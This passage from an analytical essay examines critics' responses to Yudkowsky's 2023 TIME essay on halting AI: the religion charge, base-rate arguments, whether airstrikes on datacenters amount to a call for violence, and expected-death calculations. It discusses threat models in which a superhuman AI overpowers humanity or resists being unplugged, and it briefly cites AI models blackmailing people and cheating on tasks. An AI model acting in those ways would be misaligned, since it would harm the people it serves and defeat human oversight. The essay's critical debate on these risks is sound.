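The religious comparison therefore needs a claim about method, which LeCun's remark lacks. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, made such a claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares reason like theologians because the two build long chains of abstract argument about ideal, extremely powerful beings, explain themselves in parables, and allow only two outcomes, a solution or extinction. They distinguished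 this from simply being wrong, writing that belief in a flat Earth is wrong but starts from something people think they see.

Much of this also fits the TIME essay, since Yudkowsky argued mostly by comparison and did not allow that humanity might get by with imperfect measures. But he also wrote that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, if they had "precision and preparation and new scientific insights". His view therefore relies on research and engineering to save humanity, which would be unusual for a religion.

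LeCun also made arguments that were better than the insult. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* collects an exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky from April 2023. LeCun held that AI systems would try to dominate people only if someone designed them to, "whereas we will obviously design them to not do so." He thought that debating the matter before anyone had a semi-credible design for such a system was like arguing over the sex of angels. At worst, he thought, engineers would fail to make the systems safe and would not deploy them. If he was right, premises 2 and 4 fail, because makers could build in good behaviour and would notice in time if they had not. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody knows how to build it in, and saying that we will "obviously" do it does not explain how.

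LeCun also objected that prophecies of doom make people feel helpless, so that they stop looking for solutions (The Decoder, *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*). He was still worried three years later, after he had left Meta. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, quotes him as saying that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo found no research on how warnings of an AI job apocalypse affect high school students. The worry is still reasonable, and Yudkowsky gave some cause for it. According to a commenter on Mowshowitz's post, when a podcast host asked him for advice to high school students, he told them not to expect to live long. But even if such predictions harm teenagers, that doesn't show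 they are false.

### Panic as a product

Weiss-Blatt thought the motive was money. She wrote that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at least used apocalyptic talk to sell real products, and she thought less of people "whose AI panic is their product". Her two examples were Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a social media critic who had begun lecturing about AI.

The financial evidence in Weiss-Blatt's column concerns the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, which Yudkowsky refused to sign. She reported that Elon Musk had launched the institute with a $10 million donation and that his foundation gave it 3.5 million of its 4 million euros in 2021. She gave no figures for Yudkowsky or MIRI.

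She then listed six signs of an "AI doomer" and added a seventh from Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy. A person had to show every sign to count as a doomer, and she found that Yudkowsky and Harris did. The essay fits some of the signs much better than others.

| Sign of a "doomer" | What it concerns | The TIME essay |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up fake scenarios of extinction | The conclusion, which "fake" assumes to be false | Sketches one scenario, involving proteins ordered by email |
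| Has no evidence for them | The argument | Largely fits: no study or survey |
| Has read or watched too much science fiction | The person | Cites none |
| Says AI must be stopped because of its godlike power | The position itself | Fits |
| Thinks only he and a chosen few can stop it | Status | Does not fit: he appeals to governments and "the rest of humanity" |
| Wants frightened people to support his work with money | Motive | Does not fit: no request for money |
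| Ignores trade-offs and practical details | The argument | Partly fits: he names the risk of war but not the benefits lost |

Three of the seven signs describe the person who holds the view, and a wealthy science fiction fan with a high opinion of himself could still be right about AI. The charge of self-importance would have fit the younger Yudkowsky better. Garfinkel quotes him from 2005, when he was looking for a few "brilliant" people to help him build an AI. By 2023 he was telling readers that nobody had a plan, and he did not present himself as the one who would save them.

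Weiss-Blatt's second and seventh signs are her best points, and neither depends on Yudkowsky's income. The essay offers little evidence, and Yudkowsky never weighs how a halt would harm medicine or prosperity, apart from briefly considering an exception for biology.

When readers have to rely on a speaker's word, motive matters, and this applies to every side. One step in LeCun's satirical guide to "doomerism", which Muffett reproduced in *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*, is to collect "insane levels of funding" from frightened billionaires. LeCun also accused the companies that favoured licensing large AI models of wanting to crush open-source competitors. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) notes that this accusation was probably no coincidence, because his employer, Meta, had committed to releasing models openly.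 Barnett and colleagues would lose their business if Yudkowsky got his way. In 2026, LeCun said that nobody should listen to chief executives on AI because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. Yudkowsky may have gained something from being frightening, but he was not trying to sell the technology, since he wanted governments to shut down the industry.

### Lightning, deer and bee stings

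Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, told Yudkowsky that he was far more likely to die from lightning, a collision with a deer, a peanut allergy, a bee sting or burning nightwear than from AI. "Quit stoking irrational fears," Shermer wrote. Weiss-Blatt quoted the message with approval.

The comparison with lightning was fair as a description of past deaths. By 1940, bee stings had also killed more people than atomic bombs, because no atomic bomb had been built. Insurers can estimate the risk from lightning because many people live through thunderstorms every year and a few die. But Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen if someone built a kind of machine that did not exist.

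Shermer had put the idea in a more general form in Scientific American in 2017, citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and concluding that there was plenty of time to make AI safe. Simple statistics can show how much reassurance such a record provides. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p* to find the highest rate at which a run without the event would still be at least 5 percent likely. For large *n*, that rate is about 3/*n*, so if 1,000 trials pass without the event, its rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

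If Shermer could list 300 failed prophecies of the end of the world, the upper limit on the chance that the next one is right would be 3/300, or 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of extinction is far worse than any threat from bees, and he would need about three million failed prophecies to bring the limit down to one in a million. The calculation also treats every prophecy as the same kind of trial, so a preacher's reading of the Book of Revelation counts as evidence about computer engineering. And because nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of human extinction, the success rate would be zero however great the danger had been.

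For Yudkowsky's prediction, a trial means building a superhuman AI and seeing what happens. Nobody has built one, so *n* is zero. Since (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever *p* is, the record is as compatible with near-certain extinction as with a one-in-a-billion risk. Counting today's chatbots as trials would give us some evidence if danger grows gradually with ability, because weaker systems should then already cause smaller disasters. It would give us much less if, as Yudkowsky believes, the danger begins only when an AI can overpower the people in charge of it.

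### Shermer's longer case

Shermer gave fuller reasons in July 2024, in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. He opened with the TIME essay as his chief example of dystopian thinking, but he criticised utopian thinking just as strongly. Shermer, a former evangelist, wrote that the expectation that AI will conquer death and colonise the galaxy sounded "a bit too much like religion" to him. He preferred "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a world that gets slightly better every year, as cars did when they got seat belts and then air bags.

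Four of Shermer's seven reasons for doubt concern feelings and morals. He argued that an AI would lack the emotions that evolution gave people, so it would not crave power or want anything else, and that if it did acquire feelings, it would probably learn right and wrong too. But the AI in Yudkowsky's argument needs no emotions. Shermer himself supplies a counterexample earlier in the article, where he notes that IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without knowing that it was playing a game. The philosopher Émile Torres had answered an earlier version of this case for doubt in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), calling it "a jumble of misconstrued ideas".

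The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a fifth reason, that the doom scenarios refute themselves. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand its instructions. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, however, because his AI may know what people want and not care.

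Shermer's remaining two reasons are more useful. He argued that technology develops in small steps, so engineers would see trouble coming and have time to reprogram the system. This contradicts premise 1, that superhuman AI may arrive without a clear warning. He also quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield, who judged the scenario improbable because it depends on a series of "ifs": engineers must build an AI equal to a human, the AI must come to understand how it works, improve itself to superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people must fail to pull the plug.

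Whether the whole sequence is improbable depends on how likely each step is. If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 59 percent. Some steps also make others more likely, since an AI that has made itself superintelligent is harder to unplug. Winfield's list is still useful to readers of Yudkowsky, because they can use it to estimate the probability of each step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole story.

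Like Parlmer, Shermer added that a halt would delay new drugs. He also said a list of AI risks from the Center for AI Safety was worth discussing. One of its four entries is "rogue AIs" that people can no longer control, so by then he apparently did not think every fear of that kind was irrational.

### A forecast nobody can test

If zero trials cannot reassure anyone, they cannot support Yudkowsky either. McKenzie ended by asking for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he had been wrong if the world was still there. That is a good question for a forecaster, but the essay gives no date. It predicts what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI, so a decade in which nobody does would not refute it. Yudkowsky has been less careful elsewhere. McKenzie quotes him as giving children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them will reach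 in about 2028. Even so, "a fair chance" is too vague for their survival to prove him wrong.

Barnett and colleagues made the same complaint more forcefully. They asked for a theory that predicts something about AI systems people can already examine, and they found none in the book. They did not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. In their comparison, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

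The rules of probability support the critics up to a point. An observation is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If a theory fits friendly chatbots and hostile ones equally well, neither kind is evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing people and cheating on tasks as signs of alien motives, but say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train their models to seem friendly. They can consistently give the bad behaviour more weight than the good. But if blackmail supports their theory, a long absence of such behaviour has to count against it, at least a little.

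Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. If that observation counts against the theory, the theory is testable. They suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their claims whenever the evidence changes. That would be a fault in the two men's conduct, but it wouldn't settle whether the original claims were true.

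The forecast is hard to test, partly because if there is no second try with superhuman AI (premise 4), the decisive test would kill the people who wanted the result. Such a forecast might still justify modest precautions, but Yudkowsky wanted governments to accept some risk of nuclear war. They could reasonably ask for evidence from weaker systems before accepting that risk.

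## Did the essay call for violence or nuclear war?

Some critics read the two disputed sentences, about the airstrike and the nuclear exchange, as a call for violence or for nuclear war itself, and not only for a policy that risked war. Matthew Gault made this charge in the online magazine Vice, Mike Solana in his technology newsletter, Pirate Wires, and Émile Torres in the online magazine Truthdig. Torres had still been defending the fear of superintelligence in 2017. All three objected to premise 6, the enforced worldwide halt, but described the policy in quite different ways.

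### What the three critics wrote

In VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Gault wrote that Yudkowsky wanted the world to bomb GPU clusters and "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". The essay does not call for such threats. Yudkowsky proposed an airstrike on a datacenter, and wanted the allies to go ahead even if the country that owned it might respond with nuclear weapons.

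The headline describes the essay more accurately than the article beneath it does. Yudkowsky did put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Since he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone, he would have to prefer a war that left survivors. But someone can rank two disasters without recommending either.

Gault took the United States and China as the most likely adversaries, and his best argument was that an airstrike by either on the other "would start a war, full stop". The Pentagon had shot down a Chinese balloon, and he could not imagine it showing restraint if a datacenter in San Antonio were bombed. Yudkowsky wanted both countries in the agreement, so Gault chose the wrong pair, but his reasoning applies equally to a nuclear-armed Russia outside it. Gault also pointed out that nuclear weapons exist and people know what they do, whereas the AI Yudkowsky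 feared is hypothetical. He thought the danger of nuclear war was growing, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was effectively dead and China was building more weapons.

Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, published in early April 2023, quoted from both disputed sentences but summarized Yudkowsky's position loosely. Solana wrote that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot". That chatbot was already on sale, and Yudkowsky had not said that it would kill anyone. Solana also called the proposed bombing the only violence in the story that was not speculative, but it was speculative too, since it would require an alliance, a ban and a country that broke the ban by building a cluster.

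Torres described the policy most accurately, in *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, a Truthdig column about the movement around AI risk. Torres wrote of a treaty that would authorize military strikes on countries that might be developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Torres acknowledged that Yudkowsky meant conventional first strikes, but asked what difference this made if the result was a nuclear war.

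| Critic | Paraphrase | Yudkowsky's words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gault in VICE | "threaten to nuke countries" that keep researching AI | "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" | Turns a risk of retaliation into a nuclear threat |
| Solana | "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters" | "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | Makes the country the target and leaves out the agreement |
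| Torres in Truthdig | Strikes on countries that might be developing AGI, even at the risk of a "full nuclear exchange" | "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster" | Small: Yudkowsky's trigger is the cluster, whatever its purpose |

### Would a sincere believer turn to violence?

Solana doubted that most people who predict extinction believe what they say, and he compared them to people who call abortion murder. Solana, who thinks abortion is wrong but is pro-choice, wrote that he believed only those who planted pipe bombs at clinics. He asked why the others would not plant bombs too if a factory down the street were killing newborn babies. People who expect AI to kill everyone mostly write and talk. Solana noted that Yudkowsky's "revealed preferences", meaning what his conduct shows he wants, were "podcasts generally".

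This argument works only if anyone who sincerely expects a catastrophe would use violence to prevent it. Many people would not, because they think killing is wrong or would fail. In the 1980s many people feared that a nuclear war would end civilisation, and nearly all of those who acted on that fear did so by marching and lobbying.

Violence by individuals would be particularly useless against the danger Yudkowsky describes. He believed that other researchers would carry on if a colleague quit. If so, they would also carry on if somebody killed the colleague or burned down a laboratory. Only governments could close every large cluster, so a person who accepted all six premises would have good reason to try to persuade governments, as Yudkowsky did.

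Solana's column ends with the warning "You're going to get someone killed." Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the essay in his newsletter, noticed that Solana called people insincere because they were not violent, and also held them responsible for violence by others. The two accusations are compatible if true believers are rare and one of them is unstable, which seems to be what Solana feared. He did not suspect Yudkowsky of planning to arm himself. His warning looks less far-fetched since April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. But the comparison with abortion clinics could also encourage an unstable reader, because it implies that people prove they are serious by bombing something.

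Solana wrote that he might say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds" if someone showed him real evidence of an approaching apocalypse. The line is a joke, but it suggests that he objected mainly to the claim that the danger is real and close.

Solana urged calm by recalling that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, another physicist, argued that even a tiny chance of this was a reason to stop. The work went on, and "now we have nuclear power," Solana wrote. He left out that before the first bomb was tested in 1945, physicists on the bomb project calculated that the atmosphere would not burn. Yudkowsky complained that nobody can do such a calculation for AI, which is part of premise 1, that superhuman AI may arrive without a clear warning.

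### Torres and the TESCREAL ideologies

Torres had spent about ten years promoting some of the ideas that the column attacks. Truthdig published it on 23 August 2023, five months after the essay. By then Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had coined a name for a group of ideologies that they considered dangerous. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, spells out the acronym:

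- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism is the belief that people should settle space and create, or become, new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism is close to extropianism.
- Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning and decisions.
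- Effective altruism is the movement for doing as much good as possible.
- Longtermism is the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In the paper summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the 20th century. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people who build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability.

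In the column, Torres worried most about the reasoning that if the future could hold trillions of happy people, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than billions of lives today. Torres feared that someone who believed in such a paradise could justify almost anything to protect it, and offered Yudkowsky as an example.

Torres's evidence included a post that Yudkowsky wrote three days after the essay and later deleted. Asked how many people were "allowed to die" to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough people had to survive, close enough to one another, to keep the species going, with some to spare and a sustainable food supply. That would still leave a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres took 40,000 as a cautious estimate of a viable population, subtracted it from the number of people alive, and concluded that Yudkowsky would allow 8,053,960,000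 deaths.

The subtraction is a fair reading of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he answered a question about the upper limit with a very high one. But he was not proposing a policy that he expected to kill that many people. He also mentioned the stars in the post but not in the essay, where he wrote about his partner's daughter and other people already alive. If everyone would otherwise die, a person can prefer a disaster with survivors without being a longtermist.

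Torres also used a thought experiment from a book by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the American president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who gave enough weight to future generations might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres found this "eerily similar" to Yudkowsky's proposal.

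More than 80 million people live in Germany, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Attacking Germany to prevent that risk could seem worthwhile only to someone who also counted an enormous number of future people. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was close to certain if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, and he proposed bombing a building. His plan could still lead to a nuclear war, but his reasons for accepting that danger don't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of future people.

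Torres cited more troubling evidence about Yudkowsky's attitude to secret violence. Someone asked Yudkowsky whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan pathogen laboratory in 2019. Yudkowsky, who thought there was roughly a 50 percent chance that the lab had caused the pandemic, answered that if he could do it secretly, "I probably do and then throw up a lot." The question was a time-travel hypothetical, and he added that he could think of better uses for a time machine. But he was still imagining an unlawful act by one person. His answer makes it harder to believe that he objects to such acts on principle, although it doesn't change what he proposed in TIME.

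The column also includes notes from an invitation-only AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022. Someone there suggested imitating Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist who mailed bombs to scientists and others, and someone proposed killing all AI researchers. Torres conceded that it was unclear how serious the participants were. MIRI was not directly involved in the workshop, though Yudkowsky reportedly went to a party afterwards. The notes are evidence that some people in the field were talking about violence before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have given them the idea.

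### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan answered Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan grants that the acronym can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Yet they share several assumptions, including that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. An outsider may need a name for these shared assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all.

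Brennan also thought Torres mistook thought experiments for plans. Moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases to find where their principles fail. Brennan admitted that the danger lies in effective altruists and rationalists acting on their philosophy more than most people do, but found little evidence that they carried these cases to their conclusions. Brennan wrote that they generally regard arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. People who have reorganised their lives around AI usually think it is likely and coming soon.

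Brennan argued that almost anything one nuclear power does to another may affect the risk of nuclear war. Arming Ukraine might make a Russian nuclear strike more likely, but Brennan did not think NATO should therefore have left Ukraine without help. Brennan thought Yudkowsky was making the same kind of calculation governments have made since 1945.

That is less true of the policy than of the calculation. NATO was helping a country that Russia had invaded, whereas Yudkowsky was asking governments to strike a country that might not have attacked anybody. The Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing Soviet missile sites in Cuba, although Cuba had every right to refuse American demands about its defences. American leaders were willing to risk nuclear war to stop a military build-up in another country, but Kennedy chose a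 naval blockade and negotiations instead of an airstrike.

Brennan pointed out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and could not see how anyone would enforce it without threatening military intervention. Torres could reply that one country can stop its own research and put economic pressure on others. But if the moratorium has to cover the whole world, Torres, like Yudkowsky, has to explain what to do about a government that refuses.

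### Yudkowsky's clarification and Mowshowitz's defence

Yudkowsky answered the charge that he had called for violence in the notes at the end of the reposted TIME essay. On 30 March he wrote that law always rests on force. People who break a law go to jail, and if they try to escape, guards may shoot them. A treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had learned from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein that an honest author states these consequences. He accepted that critics could argue his treaty was not worth them, but he thought it hysterical to call a proposal for law and treaty "violence", and feared that doing so might encourage terrorism.

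He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He admitted that lawful force can be wrong and that someone could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery, but he still thought the distinction important. For instance, he disliked the rules that stop people from building homes but did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them.

The next day, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant the allies should destroy a dangerous datacenter even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. If there were a nuclear exchange, in his view, that country would have started it. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and wrote that if he had wanted to break it, he would have said so "very clearly".

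The essay supports him on this point. An airstrike ordinarily means an attack with conventional weapons, and running a risk of nuclear war is not the same as planning to start one. He was less convincing when he claimed that nobody would misread the passage unless someone had lied to them about it. He had written about nuclear-armed allies and a nuclear exchange without saying who would fire first. In an online discussion, one commenter who was defending the policy thought it might include nuclear strikes, and took this back after reading the clarification.

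Yudkowsky also explained why he was so blunt. If the United States, Britain and China would bomb a Russian cluster whatever Moscow threatened, Russia needs to know this before it starts to build. Otherwise it might go ahead because it expects the allies to back down, and the allies might attack because they believe they have no choice. He blamed both world wars on this kind of uncertainty. But a clear threat prevents a war only if the other side believes it and prefers to give way. The example of 1939 therefore helps him less than he thought, because Britain publicly promised in March of that year to defend Poland and Germany invaded in September anyway.

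Mowshowitz defended the proposal on similar grounds. He argued that people ordinarily use "call for violence" to mean a call for unlawful attacks or for starting a war now. They don't use the phrase for proposing a law, even though armed police will enforce it. If it covered laws too, it would apply to nearly all of politics, and nobody could use it to condemn a lone attacker. He added that the threat to bomb a datacenter is meant to ensure that no country builds one, just as a bank has armed guards so that nobody tries to rob it.

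Mowshowitz was less certain than Yudkowsky that AI would kill everyone, and he would have left out the two disputed sentences while still asking for the ban. But he thought the proposal made sense for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs.

His claim that treaties rest on force is too broad. Many agreements last because each member benefits or because a member that cheats would lose a lot. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and nobody had to threaten military force. An alliance against large training runs could similarly refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and Yudkowsky's plan to track every GPU would make that easier. In the essay he went from tracking GPUs to bombing a cluster of them without mentioning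 any step in between.

### The country that never agreed

The comparison between the airstrike and law enforcement has a bigger problem. A bank robber is subject to the law that the guard upholds, but Yudkowsky wrote about "a country outside the agreement". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members that attacked such a state would be imposing their rule on a non-member, which goes beyond enforcing the treaty among themselves.

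Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force does not support him here, because the United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In his own example the target is Russia, which can veto authorisation, so the allies would have to claim self-defence against a computer that had not yet harmed anyone. They might be right about the danger, and Yudkowsky did not claim that lawful and right are the same thing. But he could no longer say that his critics were simply mistaking lawful force for violence.

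He partly admitted this in the note of 31 March on the TIME essay, agreeing that most treaties bind only their signatories and that threatening to strike a country that hadn't signed would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent. Without that strike, he wrote, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor shows that a state can bomb a dangerous installation without setting off a nuclear war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel was also not enforcing an agreement between the two countries, since only Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Historians still dispute whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove Saddam Hussein to pursue one in secret.

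Three years later, the podcast host Liron Shapira debated the same question with the AI engineer John Alioto in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Shapira, who shares much of Yudkowsky's fear, began by defending airstrikes against a country that violates a treaty. Alioto said this misstated the proposal, since the target might never have signed. He asked whether the allies would bomb Paris if France stayed out of the treaty and built a datacenter there, even one that only streamed video games.

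The objection about video games has some merit. In the essay, the trigger is a country "building a GPU cluster", whatever the cluster is for. Yudkowsky's later note describes a narrower target, a datacenter "that might kill everyone on Earth". But intelligence agencies can detect a large building and its power supply much more easily than they can learn what its owner will run there.

Shapira conceded that if only the United States and China made the agreement and then bombed other countries, it would be "an internationally lawless thing to do". He still thought a treaty with very broad support would be different. Yudkowsky never specified how many countries would have to join, and the alliance in his example has three named members. Alioto said that the essay did not call for vigilante attacks and that Yudkowsky was not to blame for other people's crimes. By the end, the two men disagreed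 mostly about whether lawful force by a government counts as "violence".

Yudkowsky asked governments to be ready to use military force against a country that had not agreed to their rules, even at the risk of nuclear war. He did not ask for a nuclear war or urge private citizens to attack anyone. "Violence" is a reasonable word for what he proposed, as long as the writer also explains who would be attacking whom.

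### An illustration with expected deaths

A calculation with hypothetical numbers helps show why people who dread nuclear war equally can disagree about the airstrike. Suppose that an unchecked training run has a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people, and otherwise kills nobody. Suppose that an airstrike is certain to prevent the catastrophe but has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion.

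Multiplying the number of deaths in each outcome by the chance of that outcome gives 8 billion × *p* expected deaths without the strike and 0.10 × 2 billion, or 200 million, with it. The strike therefore leads to fewer expected deaths when *p* is above 2.5 percent (200 million ÷ 8 billion).

If *p* is 90 percent, doing nothing leads to 7.2 billion expected deaths, and the strike looks like the obvious choice. If *p* is 0.1 percent, doing nothing leads to 8 million, and the strike is 25 times worse. Yudkowsky thought *p* was close to 100 percent for a superhuman AI built under the conditions of 2023. Gault and Solana thought the danger was a fantasy or at least unproven. The disagreement over the airstrike was therefore largely about *p*, although most of the angry writing was about bombs.

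Here *p* refers to one training run in one place, while the median of 5 percent in the survey the Economist cited refers to AI in general. If that 5 percent were spread evenly over 100 large training runs, *p* for each would be about 0.05 percent, far too low to justify the strike on these assumptions. Someone can therefore take the risk of extinction seriously and still oppose bombing a particular cluster.

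The threshold also moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | The strike costs fewer expected lives if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.5% |
| The strike prevents the catastrophe only half the time | 5% |
| The chance of war is 50%, and the war kills 5 billion | 31% |
| The threat alone stops nine builders out of ten, so the allies rarely have to strike | 0.25% |
| Extinction counts as 1,000 times worse than 8 billion deaths, because of future generations | 0.0025% |

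The deterrence row puts numbers on Mowshowitz's argument and assumes the threat works. A nuclear power might hide its clusters or speed up its research instead of complying, and it would have reason to fear that giving in once would bring more ultimatums. The row about future generations shows why Torres was worried, since a person who gives enough weight to people not yet born can justify the strike even when the danger is almost negligible.

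The allies could also be wrong about the target. Yudkowsky's policy applies when "intelligence says" that a country is building a cluster. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. If the allies bombed a harmless datacenter, they would risk war without stopping any dangerous AI development.

Other governments would learn from the precedent. If the United States and China may bomb a country outside the agreement because they consider its computers a threat to humanity, China and Russia could claim the right to bomb an American cluster if the United States refused to join. Some supporters of the plan accepted this when asked about it online. A state could also use the same excuse to attack a rival whose technology it merely disliked, and a calculation about a single strike would leave out all of these later wars.

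The choice between everyone dying and nobody dying is a simplification. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that careless comparisons between AI and nuclear attack can revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. AI could do serious harm without killing everyone, and governments that feared it enough to risk a war could first spend far more on safety research or cut off a country's chip supply.

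A calculation of expected deaths also leaves out moral limits on killing. It gives the same weight to a technician whom the allies kill on purpose and a person who dies because nobody stopped the training run. Many people think these deaths are morally different, just as they think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five with his organs. Most of those who died in the war would have had no say in building the cluster or bombing it. Someone who believes in such limits might still allow the strike if human extinction were nearly certain, but would want *p* to be much higher than 2.5 percent.

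The same calculation applies no matter who drops the bomb, so a lone attacker could use it with his own guesses. He would usually find that his attack was pointless because other laboratories would carry on, but he might persuade himself that his case was the exception. To rule out such an attack, Yudkowsky needs a prohibition that holds even when the calculation seems to favour one, and his answer about Wuhan leaves some doubt about whether he accepts such a prohibition.

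## Did the critics answer the essay's technical premises?

The quarrel over the airstrike was largely about how likely a training run was to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's estimate rests on premises 1 to 4, so a critic who found it absurd could have disputed any of them, but few opinion writers did. In 2023 they mostly argued against premise 6, the enforced worldwide halt, though some gave reasons to doubt premise 3, that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity. The best objections to the other premises came from bloggers and, in 2025, from the founders of an AI company.

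### The opinion writers, premise by premise

Premise 1 is that superhuman AI may arrive without a clear warning. City Journal more or less accepted it, because researchers did not agree on how to measure intelligence. The Economist assumed the opposite when it proposed waiting for plausible evidence of danger, but it gave no reason to think the evidence would come in time.

Solana mocked Yudkowsky's timing instead. He had once heard Yudkowsky make his case in person, and recalled, "I was told we would all be dying by 2027 or so". Naming a year is in tension with Yudkowsky's statement in TIME that nobody can calculate when AI will cross the dangerous thresholds.

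Solana agreed with much of the essay on premise 2, that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people. He agreed that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict, and wrote that "we can't even conceive of what a being so smart might desire or do". He also thought that building something incomprehensible is dangerous and stupid, and he wanted AI companies to be more open about their work. This is a large concession, because someone who can't conceive of what an AI would want has no basis for confidence that it would want people alive. But Solana didn't think anyone was close to building such an AI. He saw existing AI as "a very powerful mirror, trained on human language", which could do most legal work.

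Ferguson and Freedland repeated premise 2 without objecting to it, and the City Journal writer conceded it. Noonan contradicted it when she wrote that AI would be as good or bad as its creators, but she did not explain how good creators would make their AI good. LeCun wrote on Twitter that engineers would "obviously" design AI not to dominate people, but he did not explain how they would do it either.

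More writers addressed premise 3. Solana quoted the passage about emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory and called it "magic, basically", without saying which of its two steps he doubted. Laboratories do make proteins to order, as Freedland pointed out, but nobody in 2023 could turn those proteins into artificial life or into machines that build things molecule by molecule.

Four critics did give reasons. Douthat argued that extra intelligence adds little to political forecasting, and McKenzie argued that an AI cannot practise in the real world as it can at chess. The Economist suggested that people might deny a rogue AI money and power, and Ferguson repeated his colleague's remark that language models "don't manipulate atoms or bits; they manipulate us". All four were pointing to the difference between thinking and acting. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture "an entire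 alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", but faster thinking does not make a cell culture grow faster. For an AI thinking at a million times human speed, waiting a week for an experiment would be like a human waiting about 19,000 years. The AI could use the time to plan, and it might need far fewer experiments than a human scientist, but Yudkowsky does not say why it would need so few that nobody could stop it.

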